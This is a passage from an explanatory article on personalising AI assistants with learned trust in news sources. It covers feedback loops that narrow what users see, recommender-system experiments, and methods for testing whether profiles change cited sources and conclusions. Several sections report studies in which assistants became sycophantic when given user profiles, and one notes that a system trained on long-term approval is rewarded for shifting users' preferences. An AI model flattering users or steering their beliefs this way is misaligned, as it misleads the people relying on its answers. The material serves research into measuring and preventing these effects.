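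Personal weights would act on top of these built-in preferences, so two users with equally strong trust could get very different results. Suppose a model choosing between identical reports picks the agency's version 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and personal weights multiply those odds. Tom's weights favour the magazine by 4 to 1, which cancels the model's preference and gives him an even split. Maria's favour the agency by 4 to 1, which raises her odds to 16 to 1, so the model picks the agency 94% of the time. The developer therefore needs to measure the model's own preferences before setting the strength of personal weights.

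### Whether a user's politics changes the citations

If assistants already adjusted their sources to suit each user, a developer would have to allow for that as well. In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026) looked for such an adjustment in politics. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with web search on, 33 questions about each of 13 American and Japanese parties. They asked each question under three user profiles: a neutral user with no political knowledge, a well-informed progressive and a well-informed conservative. This produced 3,861 answers.

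The researchers sorted the cited sites into five classes: the party's own sites, rival parties' sites, sites where anyone can publish, media and companies, and universities and governments. They measured association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest possible). V between user profile and class of site was 0.020 in the United States and 0.019 in Japan, and neither result was statistically significant. The choice of assistant was much more strongly associated with class of site, with values of 0.328 in the United States and 0.250 in Japan. On the American questions, 67% of GPT-5's citations went to the party's own sites, compared with 17% of Claude's.

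There was an exception in the United States, where Gemini's citations (V = 0.086) and Claude's (0.103) differed slightly between users whose politics matched the party in the question and users who opposed it. GPT-5 showed no significant difference.

These results are some evidence that the three assistants did not guess whom users trusted from their politics, at least not in a way that changed the broad type of publisher they cited. But the measure puts all news media in one class, so it would record no difference if a conservative got ten links to a conservative newspaper and a progressive got ten links to a progressive one. It also can't detect a change in how an answer describes a party, and Mochizuki and colleagues cite earlier research in which models without web search shifted their answers substantially to suit a user's stated politics. And the profiles described what users believed,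 not which publishers they had approved of over a year.

The study also suggests that a weight on retrieval would affect some assistants more than others. The researchers compared each assistant's citations with results from Brave, a separate search engine they used as a stand-in. For questions about American opposition parties, the share of links to the party's own sites differed from Brave's by an average of 16 percentage points for Claude and 39 for GPT-5. Claude seems to have stayed closer to ordinary search results, while GPT-5 either searched differently or selected more heavily from what it found. If so, changing the search results would probably change Claude's citations more directly than GPT-5's.

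### Trusted collections and the open web

The strictest retrieval filter confines an assistant to an approved collection. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with open web search before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. The comparison involved a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the EU. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written between 2011 and 2013, and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

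The reviewers judged that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the answers from the collection. But they flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed (35%), often complaining that a page was partisan or an opinion piece. They flagged sources in 6% of the answers from the collection, though the two rates aren't comparable because the reviewers could flag the approved articles only for being out of date.

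The collection failed fairly safely, because answers that didn't address the question usually included a statement that the articles had too little information. When the articles covered a question, the reviewers considered 87% of the collection's answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers, although the two groups of questions differed.

Problems on the open web were harder to notice. Web answers with a flagged source were not significantly worse than the others at addressing the question, staying within its scope or reading well in Icelandic, so Tom could not rely on the quality of the prose to spot a bad source.

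A gentler approach is to give the model a list of trusted sites and ask it to prefer them. Einarsson and colleagues ran the web searches with and without such a list in the instructions. The list raised the share of citations to the listed sites from 12% to 21%, so about four in five still went to other sites. A line in Tom's memory profile about the installers' magazine might have a similarly limited effect on which pages the assistant cites. A developer who needs to strictly limit which sites are cited has to build that limit into the search itself.

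Limiting Tom's assistant to the publishers on his list would reduce its coverage, as with the Icelandic collection, and might not make its answers more reliable. Experts had checked the Icelandic articles, whereas a list learned from Tom's approvals would contain publishers whose answers he liked. It would be safer to search the whole web, use his list to label links, and tell him when his usual publishers have nothing on the question. If he asked about heat pump noise, for example, the assistant could tell him that the magazine hasn't covered it but the energy agency has measured it.

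## Checking whether the system narrows what users see

When source weights act on retrieval or ranking, they determine which publishers Tom reads. He can approve only answers he has seen, and his approvals update the weights, so a slight preference for the installers' magazine could grow each time until the magazine supplied nearly everything he reads about heating. Whether this happens depends on how the assistant uses the weights to choose what Tom sees, and on whether his own tastes change.

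### From weights to exposure

In the earlier example with two outlets, A was accurate 90% of the time and C only 60%, but Tom's approvals gave A a weight of 0.635 and C a weight of 0.827. Suppose the assistant bases each answer on one of them, choosing with a probability proportional to the weight raised to a power k:

C's share of exposure = 0.827^k / (0.827^k + 0.635^k).

If k is 0, the assistant ignores the weights. As k grows, the assistant increasingly exaggerates the difference between them. With k at 4, C's share is 0.468/(0.468 + 0.163), or 74%. The proportion of accurate reports that Tom gets is 0.9 − 0.3 × C's share.

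| How the assistant chooses | C's share | Accurate reports | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure (k = 0) | 50% | 75% | 2.00 |
| In proportion to weight (k = 1) | 57% | 73% | 1.97 |
| k = 4 | 74% | 68% | 1.62 |
| k = 10 | 93% | 62% | 1.14 |
| Top source always wins | 100% | 60% | 1.00 |

The effective number of sources is how many equally used sources would give the same spread. To calculate it, a developer squares each source's share, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total. It measures breadth, but it can't show whether a user is better or worse off. Maria's approvals, which follow accuracy, gave A a weight of 0.73 and C a weight of 0.56. With k at 4, about three-quarters of her answers would come from A, so her effective number of sources would be almost the same as Tom's. But her share of accurate reports would rise from 75% to 82%.

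So far, the system has completed the feedback loop only once. If it keeps updating the weights and Tom's habits stay the same, little more changes, because each weight is an approval rate and doesn't depend on how often the assistant uses the outlet. C's weight settles near 0.84 and A's near 0.64. With k at 4, C's share of exposure levels off at about 75%.

The result is very different if the system counts approvals without dividing by the number of answers. Suppose each outlet's share of this month's answers equals its share of last month's approvals. The ratio of C's share to A's then grows by a factor of 0.838/0.635, or 1.32, every month, because more exposure produces more approvals. Starting from equal exposure, C would supply 84% of Tom's answers after six months and 97% after a year. A developer could build this by accident, for example by ranking publishers by total thumbs-ups.

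Another problem with always choosing the top source is that one unapproved answer can rule out an outlet for good, which can hurt even a careful user. Suppose the system tries each outlet once for Maria. There is a 15% chance that she approves C's answer and not A's (0.56 × 0.26). In that case, A's weight is 0.33 and C's is 0.67. As she reads more from C, its weight drifts towards 0.56, which is still above 0.33, so the assistant will probably never use A for her again.

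### What a fixed share of exploration does

Developers of recommender systems often set aside some choices for exploration, which means showing items that the current scores don't favour. Suppose the assistant answers 20% of Tom's questions from an outlet chosen at random and the rest from the top-scoring one. C's share falls from 100% to 90%, and the share of Tom's reports that are accurate rises from 60% to 63%. With k at 4, the same exploration raises accuracy only from 68% to 69%.

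If the system has correctly ranked A highest for Maria, exploration lowers her share of accurate reports from 90% to 87%, a loss equal to Tom's gain. But if an unlucky start has put C ahead of A, exploration would help correct the ranking, because A would still supply about one answer in ten. A's weight would on average catch up with C's after about four more answers from A, which would take about 40 questions.

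Tom gets no such correction because he really does approve of C more often. To help him, the developer would have to use the explored answers to collect evidence of accuracy, such as his later bills.

### When tastes change too

The calculations above assume that Tom's approval rates are fixed. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when exposure changes what people like. Their simulation assigns a number to a user's interest in each item, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−interest)). For items that reinforce themselves, clicking the item raises interest by a small step and ignoring it lowers interest by the same step.

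When interest is zero, the rises and falls balance. Above zero, clicks are more common than non-clicks, so interest tends to grow, which makes the next click more likely. Suppose Tom's interest in the magazine starts at 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of a click, and each click or non-click moves it by 0.01, the largest step in the simulation. After about 300 showings, the chance of a click would average 88%. If his interest had started at −0.5, it would have tended to fall in the same way.

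Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They proved that interest will do this and not come back if two conditions hold. Each change in interest must be limited in size, and interest that is already high enough must keep rising on average by at least a fixed amount, with low interest falling in the same way. The result depends mainly on the second condition. In a simpler version of their model, interest can instead return to a stable level, as it might if people get bored, and it then stays bounded however often the system shows the item.

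They simulated five ways of choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 rounds. All except random choice quickly narrowed to the five items that reinforced themselves most. One of the five methods, Thompson sampling, keeps the same counts as the Beta-binomial source weights and chooses by drawing random values from the resulting distributions. It still narrowed, though more slowly than a system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests. Better predictions of what Tom will approve therefore don't prevent narrowing, and in this model they speed it up.

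Exploring with a little random noise made the system with perfect knowledge narrow faster, because the noise helped uncover the items that reinforced themselves fastest. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the narrowing. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the best remedies were continuous exploration and a pool of items that keeps growing. A news feed can rely on a growing pool because new articles appear every day. But an assistant that learns weights for publishers would have a nearly fixed pool, since few new organizations start measuring heat pumps each year.

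Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real systems infer from one item how a user will react to similar ones. In their own model, the chance of showing an item is proportional to e^(β × score). Raising a source weight to the power k gives the same formula, with k as β and the logarithm of the weight as the score. They assumed that people like high-scoring items slightly more than the system predicts, and low-scoring items slightly less. They proved that, under mild conditions, the only equilibrium is one where the system attributes no preferences to the user, and any departure from it grows.

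In their simulations, a higher β made recommendations concentrate faster on items that resembled the user's initial tastes. Slower updates reduced the effect. Source weights based on approval rates already update slowly, because the fiftieth rating changes a weight much less than the fifth. But slow updates also make it harder to recover from a bad start like Maria's.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook users for whom borderline nudity had made up more than 25% of recommended videos over a week. Each group had about 37,000 people. Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for the treated group, who then saw fewer of them and interacted with content up to 2% more. This is good evidence that a platform can reverse some narrowing without losing engagement. But the experiment didn't measure whether repeated exposure had changed anyone's tastes, as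 both models assume it does.

If the system fills gaps in Tom's record with other people's data, the narrowing can also affect some users more than others. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulated repeated updates and found that they reduced the overall variety of recommendations and made groups of users more alike. The bias grew more for women, who were a minority in the data. People with unusual but good sources could lose them in the same way.

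*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that training a system for long-term results rewards it for changing people's preferences. An assistant trained to maximize Tom's approvals over a year would score well if he became easier to please. Training it only for the next approval removes that reward, but the paper notes that systems trained this way can still shift preferences in undesirable ways.

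### What people saw on real platforms

These models show that narrowing can happen under certain assumptions. Researchers have had to study real feeds and search results, mostly about politics, to find out whether it does. Three outcomes are easy to confuse in this work: people may see a narrower range of sources, change what they believe, or become more hostile to the other side. Evidence that one of these has happened doesn't show that the others have.

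The clearest sign that an algorithm narrows what users see comes from Facebook. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly divided the 37,494 Americans who completed the first survey in early 2018 into three groups. One group was offered subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, another was offered up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News, and a control group got no offer. About half of those with an offer subscribed to at least one outlet. A browser extension recorded what 1,835 participants saw in their feeds and which news sites they visited.

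People often read what the feed put in front of them, even from outlets on the other side. Over the next two weeks, the two offers created a difference in the average slant of the news sites people visited equal to 14% of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. But Facebook showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from congenial ones, even when they had subscribed to both kinds. Levy attributed this gap in exposure to subscriptions, the algorithm and total time on Facebook, with the algorithm accounting for the largest part. The algorithm's effect grew slightly over time, which suggests it was partly learning from what people did with the posts.

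Subscribing to an outlet is similar to declaring trust in it, although Levy's participants may only have been curious, since the offer mentioned new perspectives. The experiment therefore hints at what could happen if an assistant combined a user's own list with learned weights. Tom might add the energy agency to his list, dislike two answers based on its reports, and then see few of its reports even though it was still on the list. Giving declared trust precedence over learned trust, as Gârbacea recommends, would prevent this.

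Ronald Robertson and colleagues found a different pattern on Google Search in a study published in 2023. They used a browser extension to record the results that people saw, the results they followed and the other pages they visited. According to Northeastern University, the study analysed 102,114 search results for 275 participants in 2018, and 226,035 for 418 participants in 2020. Participants' political leanings had only a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan and unreliable news Google showed them, but a more consistent relationship with what they chose to open.

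Scimex's *Are Google Search algorithms creating an online 'echo chamber'* reports that participants engaged with more partisan content overall than they saw in their search results. Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans asymmetrically select into echo chambers when searching Google, researchers conclude* reports that strong Republicans engaged with significantly more unreliable news than strong Democrats. Google's contribution was small compared with factors such as going directly to favourite sites. *Novelty in News Search* also reviews evidence that fears about personalized search are overstated and that search engines can broaden the range of news sources people use.

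This is reassuring about Google Search in those years, but it points to a risk in learning from approvals. People's choices were more partisan than their search results, and the results didn't follow the choices. A system that learned source weights from those choices would make later results more like what people had clicked on.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a connection in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They showed 1,534 Americans ranked lists of ten articles about the same event, on topics such as vaccination and climate change. Each person clicked on one article and could then like or share it. These actions changed the ranking that later participants saw.

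In one condition, all participants shared a ranking based only on clicks. In the other, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants had separate rankings, and likes and shares counted heavily. Under the second system, clicks on articles that matched the reader's politics rose by 13%. Among left-leaning and right-leaning participants, clicks on extreme articles from their own side rose by about 20%, mainly replacing clicks on centrist news. Extreme-right articles had an average position of 7.7 in the shared ranking, but 3.2 in the ranking for right-leaning readers.

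The experiment changed personalization and the reward for likes and shares together, so it can't show the effect of either one alone. In simulations based on participants' behaviour, personalization had the stronger effect on how far apart left and right readers were. The experiment also personalized by group, so it is better evidence about guessed trust than about weights learned from Tom alone. If the system learns only from Tom, his clicks can't move other people's favourite publishers up his list, but they could if it treated him as a typical customer of an installer.

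Tests with simulated users can exaggerate the danger. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West point out in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content by other routes. Real people turn down many recommendations, so a developer who simulates Tom should give him realistic approval habits, which include ignoring or disliking some reports.

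### Whether narrower exposure changed beliefs or hostility

Most experiments on beliefs and hostility have tried to make people's feeds broader or less hostile, so they test the danger only indirectly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed people less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. They did this from September to December 2020, around a presidential election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. They tested five alternatives to the platforms' rankings, including one that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, and one that added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

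The table compares these experiments with Levy's. Hostility here means disliking the other party more than one's own. Changes are in standard deviations, which measure how much people normally differ.

| Experiment | Sample and length | Beliefs | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy: opposing outlets compared with congenial ones | 17,635 people in the final survey, after about two months | No measurable change in political opinions | 0.03 lower |
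| Nyhan and colleagues: a third less like-minded content | 23,377 people, three months | No measurable change, including in belief in false claims | No measurable change |
| Stray and colleagues: five alternative rankings | 9,386 people, six months | No measurable change in news knowledge | 0.027 lower |

Both experiments reduced hostility slightly. In Levy's, offering people opposing outlets reduced the gap between their ratings of the two parties by 0.58 points on a 100-point scale. In Stray's, the gap fell by 1.5 points. For comparison, the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades. Levy suggests that people learned why the other side held its views and became less hostile without being persuaded.

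Other experiments also had mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) ran two studies alongside Nyhan's. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, one prevented Facebook users from seeing reshared posts and the other put Facebook and Instagram feeds in reverse chronological order. Stray and colleagues report that neither change affected polarization. They also cite a 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues that switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. It found mixed effects on political opinions and no effect on hostility.

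More selective changes to a feed's content have had clearer effects. When Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved polarizing posts down people's X feeds for ten days, the gap in party ratings fell by 2.1 points, according to Stray. D'Ignazi and colleagues describe work with a browser extension in which moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up a feed increased hostility and moving them down reduced it. The tone of what people read may therefore matter more for hostility than whether the source shares their politics.

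In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues reported experiments based on YouTube that deliberately created filter bubbles. Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarization. These experiments are more relevant to learned source weights than attempts to broaden a feed, but they did not test long-term exposure. Stray and colleagues also caution that experiments on simulated platforms may not generalize to ordinary use.

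The lack of effects in Nyhan's study is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Participants' share of like-minded content fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, but much of what replaced it was politically neutral, and content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. Political posts and news each made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so even a large change to the feed was a small change to all the political information a person received. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that increasing it could have a larger effect.

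Broockman and Kalla's field experiment with Fox News viewers, *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, suggests that more sustained exposure to an opposing outlet can change both knowledge and attitudes, at least on the issues that the outlet covers. If so, a user could also miss a good deal by never reading an outlet that covers what their usual ones leave out.

### From a feed to a single answer

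Some of these findings should carry over to assistants. The loop certainly can, because it needs only a system that selects sources, a user who reacts to the selection, and an update based on the reaction. Levy's finding that people read what the feed gives them probably applies even more strongly to an assistant, because Tom has no list of other sources to pick from.

Users will probably also like an assistant's answers less when it draws on a broader range of sources. Adding credible news to people's feeds reduced hostility in Stray's experiment, but it also lowered how they rated their experience on the platforms by 0.068 standard deviations. A system that learned from approvals could treat a drop like that as a sign that it had chosen the wrong sources and remove them. If a developer makes Tom's assistant include the agency's trial, the assistant shouldn't lower his source weights because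 he enjoyed the answer less.

Speed is one important difference. The average participant in Nyhan's control group saw 267 posts a day. In the model from Jiang and colleagues, 300 showings raised the chance of a click from 62% to 88%. That many showings would take just over a day at the control group's rate, but six years if Tom asks 50 questions a year about heating. The size of each step in the model is invented, and reading an answer may affect Tom more than scrolling past a post. Still, his tastes seem unlikely to spiral dramatically on such a narrow topic. A spiral is easier to imagine for someone who asks an assistant about the news several times a day.

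An assistant can also exclude sources more completely than a ranked list does. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that each step up a list made an article about 9% more likely to get a click. At that rate, the tenth article is still nearly half as likely to get a click as the first. But when an assistant reads only five pages, the sixth has no effect on the answer. In this respect, Tom is more like the automated accounts that accept every recommendation than most people on YouTube or Facebook are.

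However, an answer can broaden what Tom reads. In a feed, he can scroll past a headline about savings from heat pumps. If an answer to his question opens with the agency's trial and then explains why the magazine disagrees, he will probably read both. No feed experiment tested this, because a feed doesn't put opposing findings into one paragraph.

The small effects on political opinions are the hardest to apply to AI assistants. Americans in an election year have usually made up their minds about the parties, and a post in their feed rarely answers a question they have asked. Tom, by contrast, has asked what a heat pump would cost him, has only a weak opinion and may act on the reply. The Facebook results therefore don't rule out that source weights could change his beliefs, and experiments with AI answers are better evidence. The results on hostility matter little for heating but could matter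 a great deal if the assistant applied learned trust to politics.

### Measuring narrowing in use

A developer can count how often each publisher contributes to a user's answers, but that number may fall for more than one reason. Suppose the agency's work contributed to 30 of Tom's 100 heating answers last year and only 6 of his 80 this year. If the developer reruns this year's 80 questions with equal weights, the agency might contribute to 24. The fall from 30 to 24 would then be due to Tom asking fewer questions, and the fall from 24 to 6 to the weights. The developer has to start the rerun from Tom's original questions because the weights may also have changed the search queries.

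This comparison misses any effect that earlier answers had on which questions users ask. After a year of reading that heat pumps are expensive, Tom may have stopped asking about them. To detect this, the developer would need to keep equal weights for a randomly chosen group of users from the beginning and compare them with the other users after several months. It should also compare how much each group uses the assistant. In Levy's experiment, people appeared to spend less time on Facebook after they were offered outlets with opposing views, so users who see a wider range of sources in each answer could end up using the assistant less.

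The median user is a poor guide to how serious the narrowing is. On Facebook, the median user got about half of their content from like-minded sources, but one in five users got more than 75% from them. A developer should look separately at the users whose effective number of sources has fallen furthest and check the accuracy of the publishers those users still see.

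## Testing whether learned trust changes the answers

A developer can test how Tom's source weights affect the assistant's answers by asking the same question with his profile, without it, and with another user's profile, several times each. The other user's profile is needed because any personal text in the input may change a language model's answer, and the repeats are needed because the model can give different answers to the same input.

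1. Write the questions and the criteria for judging answers before running anything. Include questions on which Tom's favoured publishers are right and others on which they are wrong.
2. Save one set of search results for each question, so that every version can draw on the same pages.
3. Ask each question with no profile, with Tom's profile and with Maria's, starting a new conversation each time.
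4. Repeat each version several times, shuffling the search results.
5. Hide which version each answer came from, then compare the sources, the missing evidence, the errors and the conclusions.
6. Run the test again with live search, because the weights can also affect the search queries.

Suppose the assistant predicts a saving of 50 euros with no profile. If it predicts a loss of 100 euros with Tom's profile and a saving of 200 with Maria's, its answers follow the weights. If it predicts a loss of 100 euros with each profile, the cause is probably something the profiles share, such as an instruction to personalize.

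Wang and colleagues, who found that profiles lowered accuracy and removed useful options, also showed why the third version matters. They tried 20 different sets of personal information on 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers. The sycophancy was a general tendency in 57.8% of cases and specific to a profile in only 5.5%. Without another user's profile for comparison, a developer could easily mistake a general tendency for an effect of the user's own profile.

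The developer can swap the publishers' names on the two reports, leaving the text alone, to test whether the assistant favours the magazine or the view that heat pumps are expensive. Comparing the three versions can't separate these explanations. If the assistant now tells Tom he would save money, it is following the magazine's name, but if it still predicts a loss, it is following the report's conclusion. Khan and colleagues made this kind of swap with news articles, and it noticeably changed the political balance of the stories that models selected.

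### Counting publishers and viewpoints

A single answer usually has too few links to measure breadth. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), which compared AI search with ordinary Google results, found that OpenAI's search assistant cited a median of three sources per question. The developer can instead pool the citations from many answers, work out each publisher's share p, and calculate

H = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …)

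effective number of sources = e^H.

H is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when all the publishers have equal shares. Suppose four publishers supply 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the citations when the assistant has no profile. H is then 1.28, and the effective number of publishers is 3.6. If Tom's profile changes the shares to 80, 10, 5 and 5%, H falls to 0.71 and the effective number to 2.0. A simple count of publishers is four in both cases.

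The formula used earlier for two outlets, which squares the shares, would give 3.3 and 1.5 here. Squaring gives the largest publishers more weight, so the entropy formula is better at detecting the loss of publishers the assistant uses only occasionally. Either formula is reasonable, but the developer should choose one before seeing the results.

Pooling can hide narrow answers. If the assistant uses only one publisher per answer, but a different one for each of four questions, the pooled effective number of publishers is 4 even though Tom never reads two publishers on the same question. The developer should also report the average number of publishers per answer.

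The number of sources an answer cites also depends on the model. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six current models the same ten search results for each question. With no information about the user, Anthropic's models cited about seven of the ten per answer and OpenAI's about three. Comparing Tom's answers from one model with Maria's from another would therefore reveal little about the effect of their profiles.

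Four publishers can also share one viewpoint. If Tom's answers draw equally on four trade magazines that all report higher bills, the effective number is 4, but he never reads about a saving. RADio, a set of measures that Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed in 2022 for news recommenders, includes one for this problem. It compares the distribution of viewpoints in a user's recommendations with the distribution in all the articles the system could have recommended.

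The comparison can use the same entropy formula, with logarithms to base 2:

divergence = H(average of the two distributions) − average of their two H values.

The result is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose half of the available reports find savings and half find higher bills, while all the reports in Tom's answers find higher bills. The average distribution is 25% savings and 75% higher bills, which has an entropy of 0.81. The separate entropies are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5, or 0.31. If 40% of the reports in Tom's answers found savings, the divergence would be only 0.01.

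RADio also gives more weight to items near the top of a list. A developer could similarly weight the report that opens an answer more heavily than one in its last sentence. Another RADio measure, fragmentation, would show how far Tom and Maria still read about the same reports. However, an answer can match the available viewpoints and still be inaccurate. If a hundred websites copy one manufacturer's press release, an assistant that matched the web perfectly would repeat the manufacturer's claim most of the time.

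### Missing evidence, errors and changed conclusions

Before the test, someone who knows the subject should list the strongest findings on each side. A reviewer can then record whether each answer reports each finding fairly, mentions it only to dismiss it, or leaves it out.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on requests for advice. They collected the options that a model suggested to 50 personas for each of 100 questions, about 20 options per question in total. They then marked which options would be useful to each persona and checked how many of these appeared in the answers to that persona. The model's omissions of useful options varied with the persona's gender, age and physical health.

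A developer could look for the same pattern in source trust. Suppose the agency's trial is missing from 60% of heating answers for users whose weights favour the magazine, but from only 15% for everyone else. That difference of 45 percentage points would suggest that the weights are leading the assistant to omit the trial, especially if the gap disappears when the developer switches the weights off.

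Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, and the scoring must count improvements as well as harm. Sun and colleagues defined a personalization error as a question that the model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. That definition suited their study of errors, but it can't detect any benefit. If Tom's weights turn 50 correct answers in 1,000 into wrong ones and fix 20 others, accuracy falls by three percentage points. Counting only the new errors would overstate the drop as five points.

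An answer's conclusion can change even when its sources and individual facts don't. To check for this, a reviewer can record the estimate or recommendation in each answer without knowing which profile produced it. In one of Wang's experiments, reversing the preference in a user's profile reversed 94.8% of the responses. That may be appropriate for questions of taste, but reversing Tom's source weights should not reverse the assistant's estimate of his heating bill.

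### How many questions to ask

Small losses of accuracy are hard to detect. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time without profiles and 87% with them. If the developer uses different questions for the two versions, the number needed for each is about

n = 7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770.

The 7.85 comes from allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. A 100-question test would usually miss a loss of this size, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence of safety.

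Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because some questions are hard with or without a profile. If 5% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, as in the example above, about 600 questions are enough. Asking 60 questions ten times each is not a substitute, because the repeats mainly measure how consistently the assistant answers those 60.

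Tom will never ask 600 heating questions with known answers. The developer can write questions for him, but they may not resemble the ones he would ask. Pooling questions from many users would provide enough of them, but an average can hide large differences between users, so the developer should decide in advance which groups to examine separately.

### Memories that name a publisher

Hagar's experiment is the closest published test of whether trust in a publisher changes an assistant's answers. In October 2026, three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models answered five questions about the US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles. Nine came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. Each model answered each question ten times with no memory of the user and ten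 times with each of nine short memories, for 3,000 answers in total.

One stored memory contained only the information that the user "likes to read" a particular publisher, with no instruction to act on it. It made that publisher 33 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations if the publisher was left-leaning or centrist, and 39 points more likely if it was right-leaning. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect, so the increase came from the memory's content rather than from the presence of any memory.

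Anthropic's models already cited most of the articles, so the memory mainly moved the preferred publisher up the citation order. OpenAI's models cited fewer articles, and with the memory they often added a publisher they would otherwise have left out. GPT-6 Astra, for example, included a right-leaning publisher among its first three citations in 24% of answers without the memory and 78% with it.

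Hagar wrote these memories by hand, but the wording "likes to read the installers' magazine" doesn't show whether Tom said so or software inferred it from his approvals. Learned trust stored in this form would probably have a similar effect on citations. The experiment didn't measure whether the conclusions changed, and its five questions all concerned one election. The confidence intervals come from resampling answers to those five questions, so they don't show how much the effect would vary for other questions, although the effect remained when any one of the five was dropped.

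Other memories gave the user's politics or occupation, leaving the assistant to guess which sources the user trusted. Identifying the user as a Republican moved the first three citations politically to the right, by about as much as replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The shift for Democrats was smaller and not statistically significant, and occupation had no clear effect. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that a user's politics barely changed the type of site assistants cited, because that study put all news outlets in one class and so couldn't detect shifts between them.

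The most worrying memory combined distrust of the mainstream media with an interest in a theory about the election's integrity. It made the models 6.3 percentage points more likely to cite the misleading article. Almost all of the increase came from two of Anthropic's models, and Claude Opus 5.5 went from citing the article in 24% of answers to 54%. OpenAI's models never cited it. An answer can cite an article to correct it, so more citations don't necessarily mean more misleading answers. Because the memory also mentioned the election theory, the result doesn't show the effect of distrust alone. It still gives developers a reason to test notes about distrust separately from notes about trust.

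The wording of a note may also matter. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models followed a source's answer more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. Models also followed false claims far more often when they came from an apparently credible source than when they were the user's own beliefs.

This could be a serious problem for learned weights. In the earlier example, Tom approved of 84% of outlet C's reports, but only 60% were accurate. If the system turned his approvals into a note that C is "84% reliable", the model might mistake his approval rate for C's accuracy rate. A note that Tom "often approves of answers based on C" would at least be true. A developer can test both wordings by attributing a false report to C and counting how often the assistant repeats it as fact with each note.

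### Memories that describe the user

Most other tests have measured whether knowing about a user makes an assistant agree too readily. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used the chat histories of 38 students, who had each asked a chatbot an average of 90 questions over two weeks. The researchers gave five models ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

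| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

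For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it summarized. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may have mattered more than the information about the student. They didn't test the same instruction with another student's profile, so their experiment can't show whether this is right.

Adding unrelated conversations raised sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Much of the effect of the students' conversations with these models may therefore have come from having a long text in the input, whoever wrote it.

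The students also rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini wrote each explanation with and without access to the student's conversations. Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average, but the explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model could infer those views. With a very accurate inference, the rating was about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than with none. A source profile could make such inferences easier, since someone's favourite news outlets are often a good clue to their politics.

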